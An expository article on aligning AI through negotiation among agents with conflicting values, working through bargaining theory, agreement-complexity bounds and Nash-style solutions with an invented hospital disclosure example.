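# Negotiation Among Agents With Conflicting Values as a Way to Align AI

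## What value negotiation is and why it is proposed for AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend, prefer and permit. Value negotiation is one proposed approach, in which several software agents with different values exchange offers until they all accept one, or until the talks fail and some fallback takes effect. The approach draws on bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties with partly opposed interests reach agreement, and on social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' conflicting preferences into one decision.

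Value negotiation is appealing because the usual way of training language models handles conflicting values poorly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which response each annotator prefers. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared correct answer. That is fine for tasks on which people mostly agree, but when people hold different values there is no shared answer, and using a single score settles the conflict in a way nobody chose.

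*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) illustrates such disagreement with a small study of 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, seniors and LGBTQIA2+ people. Some of them rated photographs of 20 streets from 1 to 4. For one street, some LGBTQIA2+ participants rated accessibility at 4 and wheelchair users rated it at 1. The average, 2.5, reflects neither experience. Group discussion resolved some differences that came from misunderstandings, such as whether a ramp was there, but others remained. The rating data include only two people per demographic group, so the individual scores prove little, but neither side was making a mistake that more data would correct.

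### A hospital's disclosure rule

Suppose a hospital wants a rule for what an AI assistant should do when a patient talking with it reveals that they may be a danger to others. Two agents negotiate the rule: agent C, which values confidentiality, and agent S, which values safety. The table shows how much each agent values each outcome.

| Outcome | Utility to C | Utility to S |
| --- | --- | --- |
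| Never disclose | 10 | 0 |
| Always disclose | 0 | 10 |
| Disclose only on a stated serious threat | 7 | 6 |
| No agreement | 2 | 1 |

The conflict in this example is real, although the numbers are invented. The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) arose after a patient told his therapist he would kill someone and then did so. Under the ruling, as Fortune (2026) summarises it, a mental health professional with good reason to think a client seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. According to the federal health department, HHS, US privacy law also permits a provider to give a warning when they believe in good faith that it is necessary to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent threat".

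AI companies now face the same choice. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content* quotes OpenAI's stated rule that it may refer a ChatGPT case to the police if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a summer 2025 meeting where staff disagreed about which cases qualify. Investigators pressed for far more referrals than the roughly 15 to 30 the company made each year, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company worried that police who turn up unannounced can themselves do harm, particularly to a young person and the family.

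Here, an agent is a program that has values and can make, accept or refuse proposals. Its principal is the person or group it acts for. C's principals are the patients, who want to speak freely, and S's are the people a patient might hurt. Such agents have also been studied outside language models. *Nova* (2021), for example, describes a framework in which software agents with values such as patient safety and privacy negotiate over a set of norms.

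The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is by one agent's values. They represent how that agent compares a guaranteed outcome with a gamble. C is indifferent between a guaranteed threat rule and a lottery with a 70% chance of "never disclose" and a 30% chance of "always disclose", because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper that founded modern bargaining theory, that one can multiply all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing the agent's preferences. So C's 7 and S's 6 don't show that C does slightly better than S out of the threat rule.

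The last row is the fallback, or what each agent gets if there is no agreement. Bargaining theory calls this the disagreement point. Neither agent will accept a rule that gives it less. S will refuse "never disclose", which gives it 0 instead of 1, and C will refuse "always disclose", which gives it 0 instead of 2. Of the three plain rules, only the threat rule gives both agents more than the fallback.

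The agents may also apply one rule to some share of cases and another rule to the rest. Applying "never" to half the cases and "always" to the other half gives each agent an expected 5. Mixing options in this way is standard in negotiation. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) gives an example in which two agents divide a joint task fairly by having one of them take the easier role with probability 7/8 and the harder role with probability 1/8. An outside event can also serve as the lottery. In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) imagines a couple who cannot agree on whether to go to the park or the cinema and let Sunday's weather decide.

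An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative is better for one agent without being worse for another. The half-and-half mixture, at (5, 5), is not Pareto-efficient, because the threat rule gives (7, 6), which is better for both agents. The threat rule and "never disclose" are both Pareto-efficient, but S would reject "never disclose", so agents will not necessarily accept an efficient outcome.

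Mixtures of the threat rule with one of the extreme rules are efficient as well:

- half threat rule, half "never disclose": (8.5, 3)
- half threat rule, half "always disclose": (3.5, 8)

The efficient agreements that leave neither agent below its fallback range from (9.5, 1) to about (2, 8.9). C wants to be near one end and S near the other. This is a bargaining problem as Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, because there are several Pareto-efficient outcomes and the agents' preferences over them conflict. They add that much research on cooperation between learning agents studies an easier case, with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can agree on.

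An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that C and S each secretly write down one of the three plain rules, and that a rule takes effect only if both write the same one. Both writing the threat rule is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone gets its fallback. But it is also an equilibrium for C to write "never" and S to write "always", which gives them (2, 1). If C switches to "always", it gets 0, and if it switches to the threat rule, the answers still don't match, so C still gets 2. S cannot do better by switching alone either. Both agents would prefer (7, 6), but neither can reach it unless the other also switches.

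### Negotiation, voting, debate and aggregation

Several other procedures also start from conflicting values and end with one decision, but negotiation lets any party block an agreement. Kıbrıs describes this as a central asymmetry in the bargaining model: an agreement needs every bargainer's consent, but any one of them can bring about the fallback by refusing.

In a vote, a counting rule turns the ballots into an outcome that binds the losers. If a second safety agent with the same utilities as S joined the hospital's talks, "always disclose" would beat the threat rule by two votes to one under majority voting, and C would have to accept a utility of 0. Under negotiation, C could walk away and keep 2, so the two safety agents would have to offer an outcome worth more than 2 to C.

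In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a method of AI safety, two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim, and a human judge picks the winner. Each system's only goal is to win, so one's gain is exactly the other's loss (Collina, Goel and colleagues, *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, 2025). The hope is that the honest system will win, because lying is harder than refuting a lie. That is a reasonable hope for questions of fact. But if C and S argued before an ethics committee, the committee would have to rely on its own view of how much confidentiality matters, and neither agent would have a reason to seek a compromise unless it expected the committee to favor one.

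Aggregation leaves the decision to a designer, who chooses how to weight each agent's values and adds them up. With equal weights on the two agents' utilities, the threat rule wins, with a total of 13 against 10 for either extreme. If the designer counts C's utilities three times, "never disclose" wins with 30 against 27, and S gets less than its fallback. The calculation gives the designer no basis for choosing the weights. Even equal weights are not neutral, because the agents' utilities have no common scale.

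Training on human feedback is also a form of aggregation, though a less visible one. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that the most common form of reward model, given unlimited comparisons and freedom to assign each response any score, ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does. Under this 18th-century voting rule, a response's score is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60 annotators rank the three disclosure rules as C does and 40 rank them as S does. "Never disclose" then scores 0.6, the threat rule 0.5 and "always disclose" 0.4. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable options over polarising ones, but here it ranks an extreme rule first, and the 40 have no way to refuse it.

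These procedures sometimes overlap. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the feasible agreements, given the fallback. Kıbrıs explains that theorists read such rules either as predictions of what negotiators will do or as advice from an arbitrator. A designer who feeds everyone's utilities into the arbitrator's formula is aggregating, even if the method is called bargaining. The fallback still protects each party, but the parties don't exchange proposals.

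### Three proposed uses

The proposals to align AI through agents with conflicting values fall into three groups. The first is a training method. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) give two copies of a language model opposed personas and train one copy on their negotiations, with no reward if they fail to agree. The second is a decision procedure in which an AI system works out what the people affected by a choice would agree to and acts on that. The third is competition between rival models, which Collina and colleagues analyse. A user consults several models, each misaligned in its own way, and the models don't have to agree with one another.

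The decision procedure comes from contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that people with different values can find out what to do by asking what they would agree to under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines an agreement as an arrangement that each party expects to leave it better off than its best outside option, reached without deception, manipulation or coercion. Negotiating with everyone affected is usually impossible, so the paper proposes a range of substitutes. The one that takes the most resources is a negotiation among real people, as in a citizens' assembly. It takes fewer for the AI system to simulate the negotiation from models of the people concerned, and fewest for it to apply a rule that stands in for an earlier bargain. The system should choose whichever method has the greatest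 expected benefit after accounting for the computation, time and information it uses. A hospital assistant in the middle of a conversation would then normally follow its disclosure rule, and would simulate a new negotiation only for a case that the rule fits badly.

Simulated negotiations vary a lot in how much bargaining they include. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) models the moral evaluation of an action as a hypothetical negotiation in which each affected agent can raise reasons for or against it, based on values such as wellbeing. As described in the paper, the framework reaches its verdict in a single step, without the back-and-forth of real bargaining, so it is close to aggregation. Mushkani and colleagues instead propose "negotiative alignment", which would adjust each group's weight over repeated rounds so that a minority's objection stays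 visible rather than being lost in an average.

### The argument in five premises

The case for letting agents with conflicting values negotiate, and then acting on what they agree, rests on five premises.

1. Each agent can state its values truthfully enough to bargain. S needs some idea that the threat rule is worth 7 to C and not 3. Nash built this into his model by assuming that each bargainer has full knowledge of the other's tastes. The forum note *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents* treats it as a task, and has the agents begin by sharing their values with each other.

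2. Some agreement is better for all the agents than the fallback. In the hospital's case the threat rule is such an agreement, because the payoffs make it so. Nash, too, considered only situations in which both sides could gain.

3. The agents find such an agreement in the time they have. If the assistant goes into service on Monday and the talks are still going on, C and S get 2 and 1, however good the deal they were about to reach.

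4. With many agents, the result is stable and hard to manipulate. Doctors, families and the police also have a stake in the disclosure rule. If each had an agent, the agreement would have to survive side deals among some of them, and no agent should be able to improve its share by misreporting its values.

5. What the agents agree on is good for the people concerned. C and S bargain over their own utilities. The threat rule serves patients, and the people whom patients might harm, only as far as those utilities reflect what is good for them.

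## What counts as agreement, and how much communication it takes

C and S converge on beliefs if they come to expect the same results from each disclosure rule. They converge on an action if both accept the same rule, perhaps for different reasons, and on values if they adopt a shared objective, meaning a single utility function that both pursue. The case for value negotiation depends on agents being able to agree on an action in the time they have, but the best-known theorems on how long agreement takes are about beliefs.

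### Same beliefs, different rankings

Suppose C and S have studied the same records and expect the same results from each rule over ten years. The figures are invented.

| Rule | Patients who stop talking openly | People hurt whom a warning would have protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never disclose | 0 | 10 |
| Disclose only on a stated serious threat | 90 | 4 |
| Always disclose | 300 | 0 |

Each agent starts from 10 points. C loses one for every 30 patients who fall silent, and S loses one for every person hurt. The three rules therefore have utilities of 10, 7 and 0 for C and 0, 6 and 10 for S, as in the hospital example. The agents have shared all their facts but still rank the rules in opposite orders. New evidence could change the figures, but it would end the conflict only if one rule scored highest for both agents.

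If both accept the threat rule, they agree on an action. C accepts it because most patients keep talking, and S accepts it because it protects six of the ten people. Neither has changed its values, and C would go back to "never disclose" if S lost the power to refuse.

The agents could go further and agree on values. They might both adopt an objective that deducts one point for every 30 patients who stay silent and one point for every person hurt. The threat rule would then lose 7 points and each extreme rule 10, so both agents would prefer the threat rule without bargaining. They would also agree about the next case, which the threat rule may not cover.

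### Why people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree

The theory of agreement on beliefs starts from a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it sees any private evidence, and its posterior is what it believes afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

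Common knowledge is a stronger condition than it may seem. In the hospital version of a standard example, patients who mention violence come in four equally common types, and only types 1 and 4 are dangerous. C's evidence shows whether a patient belongs to types 1–2 or types 3–4. S's evidence shows only whether the patient is type 4. Suppose the patient is type 1. C knows only that the patient is type 1 or 2, so it puts the chance of danger at 1/2. S knows only that the patient is type 1, 2 or 3, so it puts the chance at 1/3.

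Each agent can already work out the other's estimate. C's estimate is 1/2 for any patient, and S's is 1/3 for both of the types that C considers possible. But S can't rule out type 3, and if the patient were type 3, C would not know whether S's estimate was 1/3 or 1. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ without contradicting the theorem.

Now S announces 1/3. If the patient were type 3, this would let C rule out type 4, and C's estimate would drop to 0. C instead repeats 1/2, so S can rule out type 3, and S's estimate rises to 1/2. S learned something from C's repeated estimate, although neither agent revealed its evidence.

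### How long the conversation takes

Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long such an exchange might last. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson first conjectured that it might be extremely long, which would explain why honest, rational people still disagree, but he found that it can be short.

Aaronson's agents want to estimate some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a patient will carry out a threat. They take turns announcing their estimates, and each updates on what it hears. He counts them as agreeing once their estimates are within a tolerance ε of each other, except with failure probability δ. Two agents with a common prior agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. To be within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages. If the tolerance and failure probability are both 0.1, the maximum is 1,000 messages.

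The proof tracks the square of an agent's estimate, averaged over all the situations the prior allows. This average rises as an agent learns, because its estimates vary more from one situation to another. While the agents still disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message leaves the receiver with an average more than δε² above the sender's. The average can't exceed 1, because the estimates can't, so disagreement this large can last for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

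This limit doesn't depend on how much the agents know. If C and S had each read a different million patient files, 64 messages would still be enough for the looser standard. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends the result to agents that report only which action they would take, instead of a full estimate. The number of rounds still depends on ε and δ, not on how many quantities their beliefs cover.

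Two features of Aaronson's model limit what it can tell us about negotiation:

- The agents update in a way that people rarely do. If Bob thinks something has a 5% chance and Alice tells him she thinks 90%, Alice should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. Aaronson remarks that real adversaries do not usually enter an argument expecting to convince or to be convinced.
- Agreement need not be accurate. Two agents that ignore all their evidence and both say 1/2 agree before they have exchanged a message. Aaronson calculates the failure probability from the agents' own prior, which may be badly wrong about the world. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the question of when an agreed estimate is approximately correct among those that his result leaves open.

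### Nayebi's model of alignment as agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, applies this theory to alignment. He no longer assumes a common prior, and he lets the agents discuss several objectives. He calls the goal ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement, and the model has these parts:

- M is the number of objectives. An objective is a function f that gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. Nayebi's examples include helpfulness, honesty and privacy.
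- N is the number of agents, counting both humans and AI systems.
- D is the number of possible states in a task, or in the largest task if there are several. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a patient's case, D is 2²⁰, or about a million. With 40 facts it is about a trillion.
- ε is the tolerance and δ the failure probability, as in Aaronson's model.
- ν is the prior distance, the smallest total change in probabilities that would give two agents the same prior. If C starts with a 50% chance that a patient is dangerous and S with 70%, they differ by 0.2 on "dangerous" and by 0.2 on "not dangerous", so ν is 0.4.

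The agents take one objective at a time. In each round they send out their current expected score for it, and each receiver crosses off the states in which the sender would have sent a different number. They continue until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, which they all adopt. From there they follow Aaronson's procedure. They stop when, for every pair of agents i and k and every objective j,

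Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ ) > 1 − δⱼ,

where Eᵢ[fⱼ] is the score that agent i expects on objective j given everything it has learned.

Nayebi proves a lower bound and an upper bound on the communication this takes. The lower bound is Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits, where Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". This bound applies however the agents organise their conversation, even if they have unlimited computing power. N² appears because the proof counts pairs of agents, and N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, also contains this proof.

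The upper bound is O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages, where O means "at most this much, up to a constant factor". The first term bounds the messages needed to find a common prior. As long as the agents disagree, roughly N messages are enough to surprise at least one of them, and a surprised agent can rule out states it had thought possible. Each of the N agents can do this at most about D times, which gives N²D messages for each of the M objectives. The second term bounds the messages needed for Aaronson's procedure once the agents share a prior. Nayebi shows that the bound still holds if the agents send only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers.

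The next table shows how the bounds grow when one quantity changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Lower bound | Upper bound, first term | Upper bound, second term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as many agents | × 100 | × 100 | × 10,000,000 |
| Ten times as many objectives | × 10 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| Ten times as many states | no change | × 10 | no change |
| ε cut from 0.1 to 0.01 | × 2 | no change | × 100 |

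### How much weight the bounds can bear

The lower bound describes a worst case. Nayebi proves that agents need this much communication for some objectives and priors, but a particular hospital's case may need far less. He also leaves the constant factor unstated, so the formula gives the rate at which the required communication grows but not the number of bits.

Constants can matter a lot. When Aaronson limits his two agents to two-bit messages, his bound is still "order 1/(δε²)", but the constant in his proof is 3,072. For agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4, the limit rises from 64 messages to 196,608. He says he did not try to reduce the constant.

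If the constant in Nayebi's lower bound were 1, ten agents discussing five objectives to a tolerance of 0.01 would need about 3,300 bits, or about 400 characters of text, which software can exchange easily. The bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, M, although Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The bound becomes prohibitive when M is enormous, as when every state of a large task needs its own objective.

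Communication also doesn't always grow with the square of the number of agents. Aaronson extends his result to N agents that share a prior and pass messages through a network. They need on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the largest number of steps between any two agents. If everyone talks through a central hub, d stays at 2 however many agents join, so ten times as many agents need only about ten times as many messages. This is consistent with Nayebi's result, which counts bits rather than messages and doesn't require a shared prior. Together, the results suggest that similar starting beliefs and a network with short paths between agents can greatly reduce communication.

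The N⁷ in the upper bound is even less useful for predicting how much communication the agents will need. An upper bound only guarantees that they will finish by that point, and they may finish much sooner. Nayebi assumes the worst network, a ring, and requires a much smaller failure probability for each pair so that all the pairs agree together. His calculation also squares δ, which Aaronson's formula does not. Putting Aaronson's formula through the same steps gives a smaller second term, M²N⁵/(ε²δ).

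The number of states, D, is a more serious concern. Nayebi gives a stronger lower bound of Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits for agents that first build a common prior by a particular method and update only gradually on each bit they receive. D drops out if the agents start with the same prior, because ν is then 0. Otherwise, the number of bits required can grow in proportion to D, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact about a case.

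Agents with limited computing power have to estimate one another's expectations by sampling possible cases. Nayebi proves that the number of samples needed can be exponential in D when the disagreement depends on a very rare event. Similarly, if only one of the hospital's patients in a hundred thousand will act on a threat, C and S could examine thousands of simulated cases without finding one of the kind they disagree about.

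Nayebi also calculates that for two agents with a common prior, one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, the number of computing steps could have about 19 trillion digits. Aaronson's limit for perfect reasoners with the same ε and δ is eight messages. But the larger figure is an upper bound for one algorithm, and it comes from requiring the agents' conversation to resemble one between perfect reasoners. The resemblance can be loose, since an observer's verdicts on the two conversations may differ in probability by as much as 1/2. Two agents that always say 1/2 would meet the tolerance at once. So the figure shows how much computation it may take to imitate an ideal reasoner even roughly, but it is little evidence of how long ordinary agents need to agree.

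All these results count messages, bits or computing steps. Whether the agents meet a real-time deadline also depends on how fast they work.

### Whether the bounds reach conflicts of interest

In Nayebi's model, all the agents estimate the same functions. They may disagree about the state of the world, and therefore about the score, but they have no separate stakes in the outcome. The model covers disagreements of belief and judgement but not conflicts of interest.

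The hospital example shows this even if the objectives are the agents' own utilities. Let one objective be the value of each rule to C, and another its value to S. After a successful exchange, both agents believe that the threat rule is worth 7 to C and 6 to S, and that "never disclose" is worth 10 to C and 0 to S. They have reached ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement and still want different rules. The exchange is useful because agents need to know each other's values to bargain well, but they still have to bargain.

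Nayebi notes that the framework can also cover agreement on the best action, given a utility function for the task. The difficulty remains, because C and S each have their own utility function. They can agree that "never disclose" is best by C's function and "always disclose" is best by S's, but they would still have to decide which function to use, or how to compromise between them.

One could treat the conflict between C and S as a disagreement of belief, by supposing that there is a correct score for how acceptable each rule is and that C and S start with different estimates of it. Nayebi's model fits this reading well, since he compares the agents' messages to the ratings and pairwise preferences that developers collect in training on human feedback. But Halpern and colleagues object to that kind of training on the grounds that a conflict of values is not an error, and the same objection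 can be made here. If C cares about confidentiality for its own sake, learning that S prefers "always disclose" gives C no reason to care less about confidentiality.

Nayebi replies to the related objection that real agents may not cooperate. In the 2025 version, he says the AI system is aligning to a function the human already prefers, so the human has every reason to cooperate. He adds that agents that don't cooperate would only make matters worse and might prevent convergence. In the 2026 version, he describes the model as a best case and says that the case with strategic misreporting "can only be harder".

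That is a good reply if the agents' task is still to reach the same expected scores, because lying doesn't help a group of agents form accurate beliefs about one another. But negotiators only have to accept the same rule. C can propose the threat rule and S can accept it, though the two may still disagree about how many patients each rule would silence. There are only three plain rules, so C needs just two bits to name one. A deal can therefore take much less communication than agreement on beliefs. It can also fail when the agents agree on every belief, because each is holding out for a better share. We can't infer from Nayebi's lower bound how long a negotiation will take in either case.

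Nayebi advises keeping M small. He suggests that people agree on a short list of values for AI systems and that developers concentrate on the situations where errors are most dangerous. In a June 2026 talk, he gave the more general principle that people should avoid in practice anything that is already inefficient for ideal, cooperative agents. This is a sensible way to save communication. A coding assistant doesn't need a position on every moral question. For the short list, Nayebi proposes a set of objectives for corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

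A short list helps less when the values on it conflict. If the hospital's list contained only confidentiality and safety, C and S would both sign it but still disagree about what the assistant should do when a patient makes a threat. Dropping one value would settle the matter, but C and S would then have to negotiate over which one.

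## What bargaining theory says the agents will settle on

Agents that know each other's values still have to choose among several acceptable deals. Bargaining theorists try to predict which one they will choose, using only the agents' utilities for the possible outcomes and for the fallback.

### Nash's model

Nash describes a negotiation by its fallback and its feasible set, which contains every pair of utilities the agents could reach by agreement. In the hospital example, the set includes (7, 6) for the threat rule, (10, 0) and (0, 10) for the extreme rules, and every mixture of these.

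The model does not cover agents with absolute values. Suppose C would give up anything else for even a slightly better chance of avoiding every breach of confidence. It would prefer any lottery between "never disclose" and "always disclose" to the threat rule, however small the chance of "never disclose". No lottery would be exactly as good as the threat rule, so C would have no utility number for that rule.

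The theory also can't support the second premise of the argument for value negotiation, because the theory assumes that both agents could gain from a deal. Their fallbacks determine whether they can. If failed talks left C with 5 and S with 7.2, no rule or mixture would give both agents at least that much, because S can get at most about 7.1 when C gets 5.

Nash's 1950 paper doesn't model offers and counter-offers. It sets out properties that a deal between rational, equally skilled bargainers should have, and proves that only one rule has them all. Kıbrıs states them as four axioms:

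- Pareto efficiency: the agents settle on a Pareto-efficient deal.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the two agents swap places, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the deal the agents would have chosen is still available, they still choose it. Nash's readers often call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

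The only rule that satisfies all four picks the deal with the largest product of gains over the fallback. If u is an agent's utility from the deal and d is its utility from the fallback, the Nash solution maximises

(u_C − d_C) × (u_S − d_S).

In the hospital example, the fallback is (2, 1), so the threat rule gives each agent a gain of 5. The product of the gains is 25, and no mixture gives a higher product.

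| Agreement | Gain to C | Gain to S | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half threat rule, half "never disclose" | 6.5 | 2 | 13 |
| 90% threat rule, 10% "never disclose" | 5.3 | 4.4 | 23.3 |
| Threat rule | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% threat rule, 10% "always disclose" | 4.3 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| Half threat rule, half "always disclose" | 1.5 | 7 | 10.5 |

We can follow the short proof using the hospital's numbers. Scale invariance lets us subtract the fallback from each agent's utilities and divide by 5, so that the fallback becomes (0, 0) and the threat rule (1, 1). "Never disclose" becomes (1.6, −0.2) and "always disclose" (−0.4, 1.8). These two pairs each add up to 1.4 and the threat rule adds up to 2, so no mixture of the three rules adds up to more than 2. We can therefore enlarge the set of deals to a symmetric one in which still no pair adds up to more than 2. In that larger set, symmetry and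 efficiency require (1, 1). The real set is smaller but also contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence the agents choose it there too.

The same argument works for any convex feasible set. If some deal added up to more than 2 after the rescaling, mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product.

### Prediction or advice

Nash meant his solution as a prediction and justified the symmetry axiom by assuming that the bargainers are equally skilled. Others use the solution as a standard of fairness. *S2T-RLHF*, a 2026 paper on training language models with human feedback, describes Nash bargaining as a fair and Pareto-efficient way to divide joint gains. But equal skill among the negotiators doesn't make the result fair to the people they represent.

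Models of the negotiation itself give some support to the Nash solution as a prediction. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the players' steps in the negotiation. Kıbrıs reports that the outcome of a game of alternating offers also approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient.

If one agent is the stronger bargainer, theorists raise each agent's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength before multiplying the gains. The hospital's threat rule remains the solution as long as C's exponent is no more than twice S's and S's is no more than 1.75 times C's. The range is this wide because S loses two points for each point C gains when the rule moves towards "never disclose", and C loses 1.75 points for each point S gains when it moves towards "always disclose".

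Another limitation is that the model's only inputs are utilities. Kıbrıs notes that two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same fallback must have the same solution, however different their subjects, and that critics have objected to this. A dispute over parking spaces would have the same solution as the hospital's dispute over confidentiality if the payoffs and fallback were the same. If some values deserve protection no matter what the bargainers would trade them for, the theory cannot represent that.

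### Two rival solutions

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's axiom of contraction independence because they thought an agent's share should depend on how much it could have hoped for. They derived a different solution from the new set of axioms.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. The most each agent could get from a deal the other would still accept is 9.5 for C and about 8.86 for S, so C could gain at most 7.5 and S at most 7.86. The largest equal fraction is about 65%, which gives utilities of about 6.85 for C and 6.08 for S. The hospital would apply the threat rule to 98% of cases and "always disclose" to the other 2%. S does slightly better than under the Nash solution because its maximum gain is slightly larger than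 C's.

To see how this breaks contraction independence, suppose a regulator caps "always disclose" at 10% of cases. The original deal used it for only 2%, so that deal is still available. But the cap lowers the most S could get to 6.4, which moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about (7.5, 5.0) and leaves S more than a point worse off. The Nash solution stays at (7, 6).

The Nash solution has a different fault. New options can make an agent worse off even when they leave the other agent's highest possible payoff unchanged. Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement axiom, individual monotonicity, prevents this. In a simpler dispute, the fallback is (0, 0), each side's favourite rule gives it 10 and the other side nothing, and a compromise gives both sides 7.5. If a second compromise worth (10, 7) becomes available, the Nash solution switches to it because the product of the payoffs rises from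 56.25 to 70, and the second agent drops from 7.5 to 7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would mix the new compromise with some of the second agent's favourite rule, giving both sides about 7.7.

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced the egalitarian solution, which gives both agents the same gain over the fallback and makes that gain as large as possible. In the hospital example, it picks the threat rule, (7, 6), since each agent gains 5. Kıbrıs shows that it satisfies an even stronger form of monotonicity, under which no agent loses when the feasible set grows.

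The egalitarian solution gives up the axiom of scale invariance. If S doubled all its utilities, its preferences would be the same, but the threat rule would seem to give it a gain of 10 against C's 5. To equalise the gains, the egalitarian solution would apply "never disclose" to a third of cases. S would be worse off only because it had written its values in larger numbers. The egalitarian solution therefore makes sense only if a point of C's utility can be compared with a point of S's, and Nash's definition of utility doesn't provide a way to compare them.

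*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents these solutions as three formulas a developer can use to turn two agents' scores into one number to optimise. One of its examples shows that the choice of formula affects how agents fare if they dislike risk. Two agents divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. The first values a share in proportion to its size, while the second values a share at its square root and so would much rather have half the pie for certain than toss a coin for all of it. The Nash solution gives the first agent two thirds of the pie, and the other two solutions give it about 62%. Kıbrıs notes that under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, an agent generally gains when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. An agent that represents cautious people could therefore get less for them because they are cautious.

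### How fallbacks change the agreement

Now suppose a new law sets out what happens when a hospital has no agreed rule, raising S's fallback from 1 to 5 and leaving C's at 2. Both agents value the three rules as they did before. The Nash solution stays at the threat rule until S's fallback passes about 3.1, then moves in S's favour. When S's fallback reaches 5, the solution is about (5.4, 6.9), and the hospital discloses automatically in 23% of cases.

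| Solution | S's fallback is 1 | S's fallback is 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | (7, 6) | (5.4, 6.9) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.85, 6.08) | (5.0, 7.1) |
| Egalitarian | (7, 6) | (4.5, 7.5) |
| Utilitarian | (7, 6) | (7, 6) |

The utilitarian solution, in the last row, maximises the sum of the utilities regardless of the fallback. The other three solutions shift in S's favour because S now has less to lose if the talks fail, so S has a motive to overstate its fallback.

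The argument for letting an AI system's goals depend on the agents' fallbacks is that an agreement has to be worth keeping. If a deal gave S 4 when it could get 5 by walking out, S would walk out, so a solution that ignores fallbacks may recommend deals that agents won't keep. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, add that a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger position.

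The argument against letting fallbacks shape the agreement is that a good fallback is often a sign of power. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in a society over time. Rawls rejected "To persons according to their threat advantage" as a basis for political justice. Similarly, a large AI company can usually do without any one user, while a user may depend heavily on the company's product. If agents negotiated the product's rules on behalf of both, the company's stronger position would pull the rules towards its values, even though being stronger doesn't mean its values deserve more weight.

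Another philosopher, David Gauthier, took a middle position. According to Koons (1994), Gauthier defined justice as the division of the benefits of cooperation that makes the smallest relative benefit as large as possible, measured from a state of nature without coercion. This is close to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with the fallback corrected for coercion. If S had raised its fallback by threatening to leak patients' records, the increase would not count under Gauthier's standard. It is less clear whether an advantage from a law or from wealth should count.

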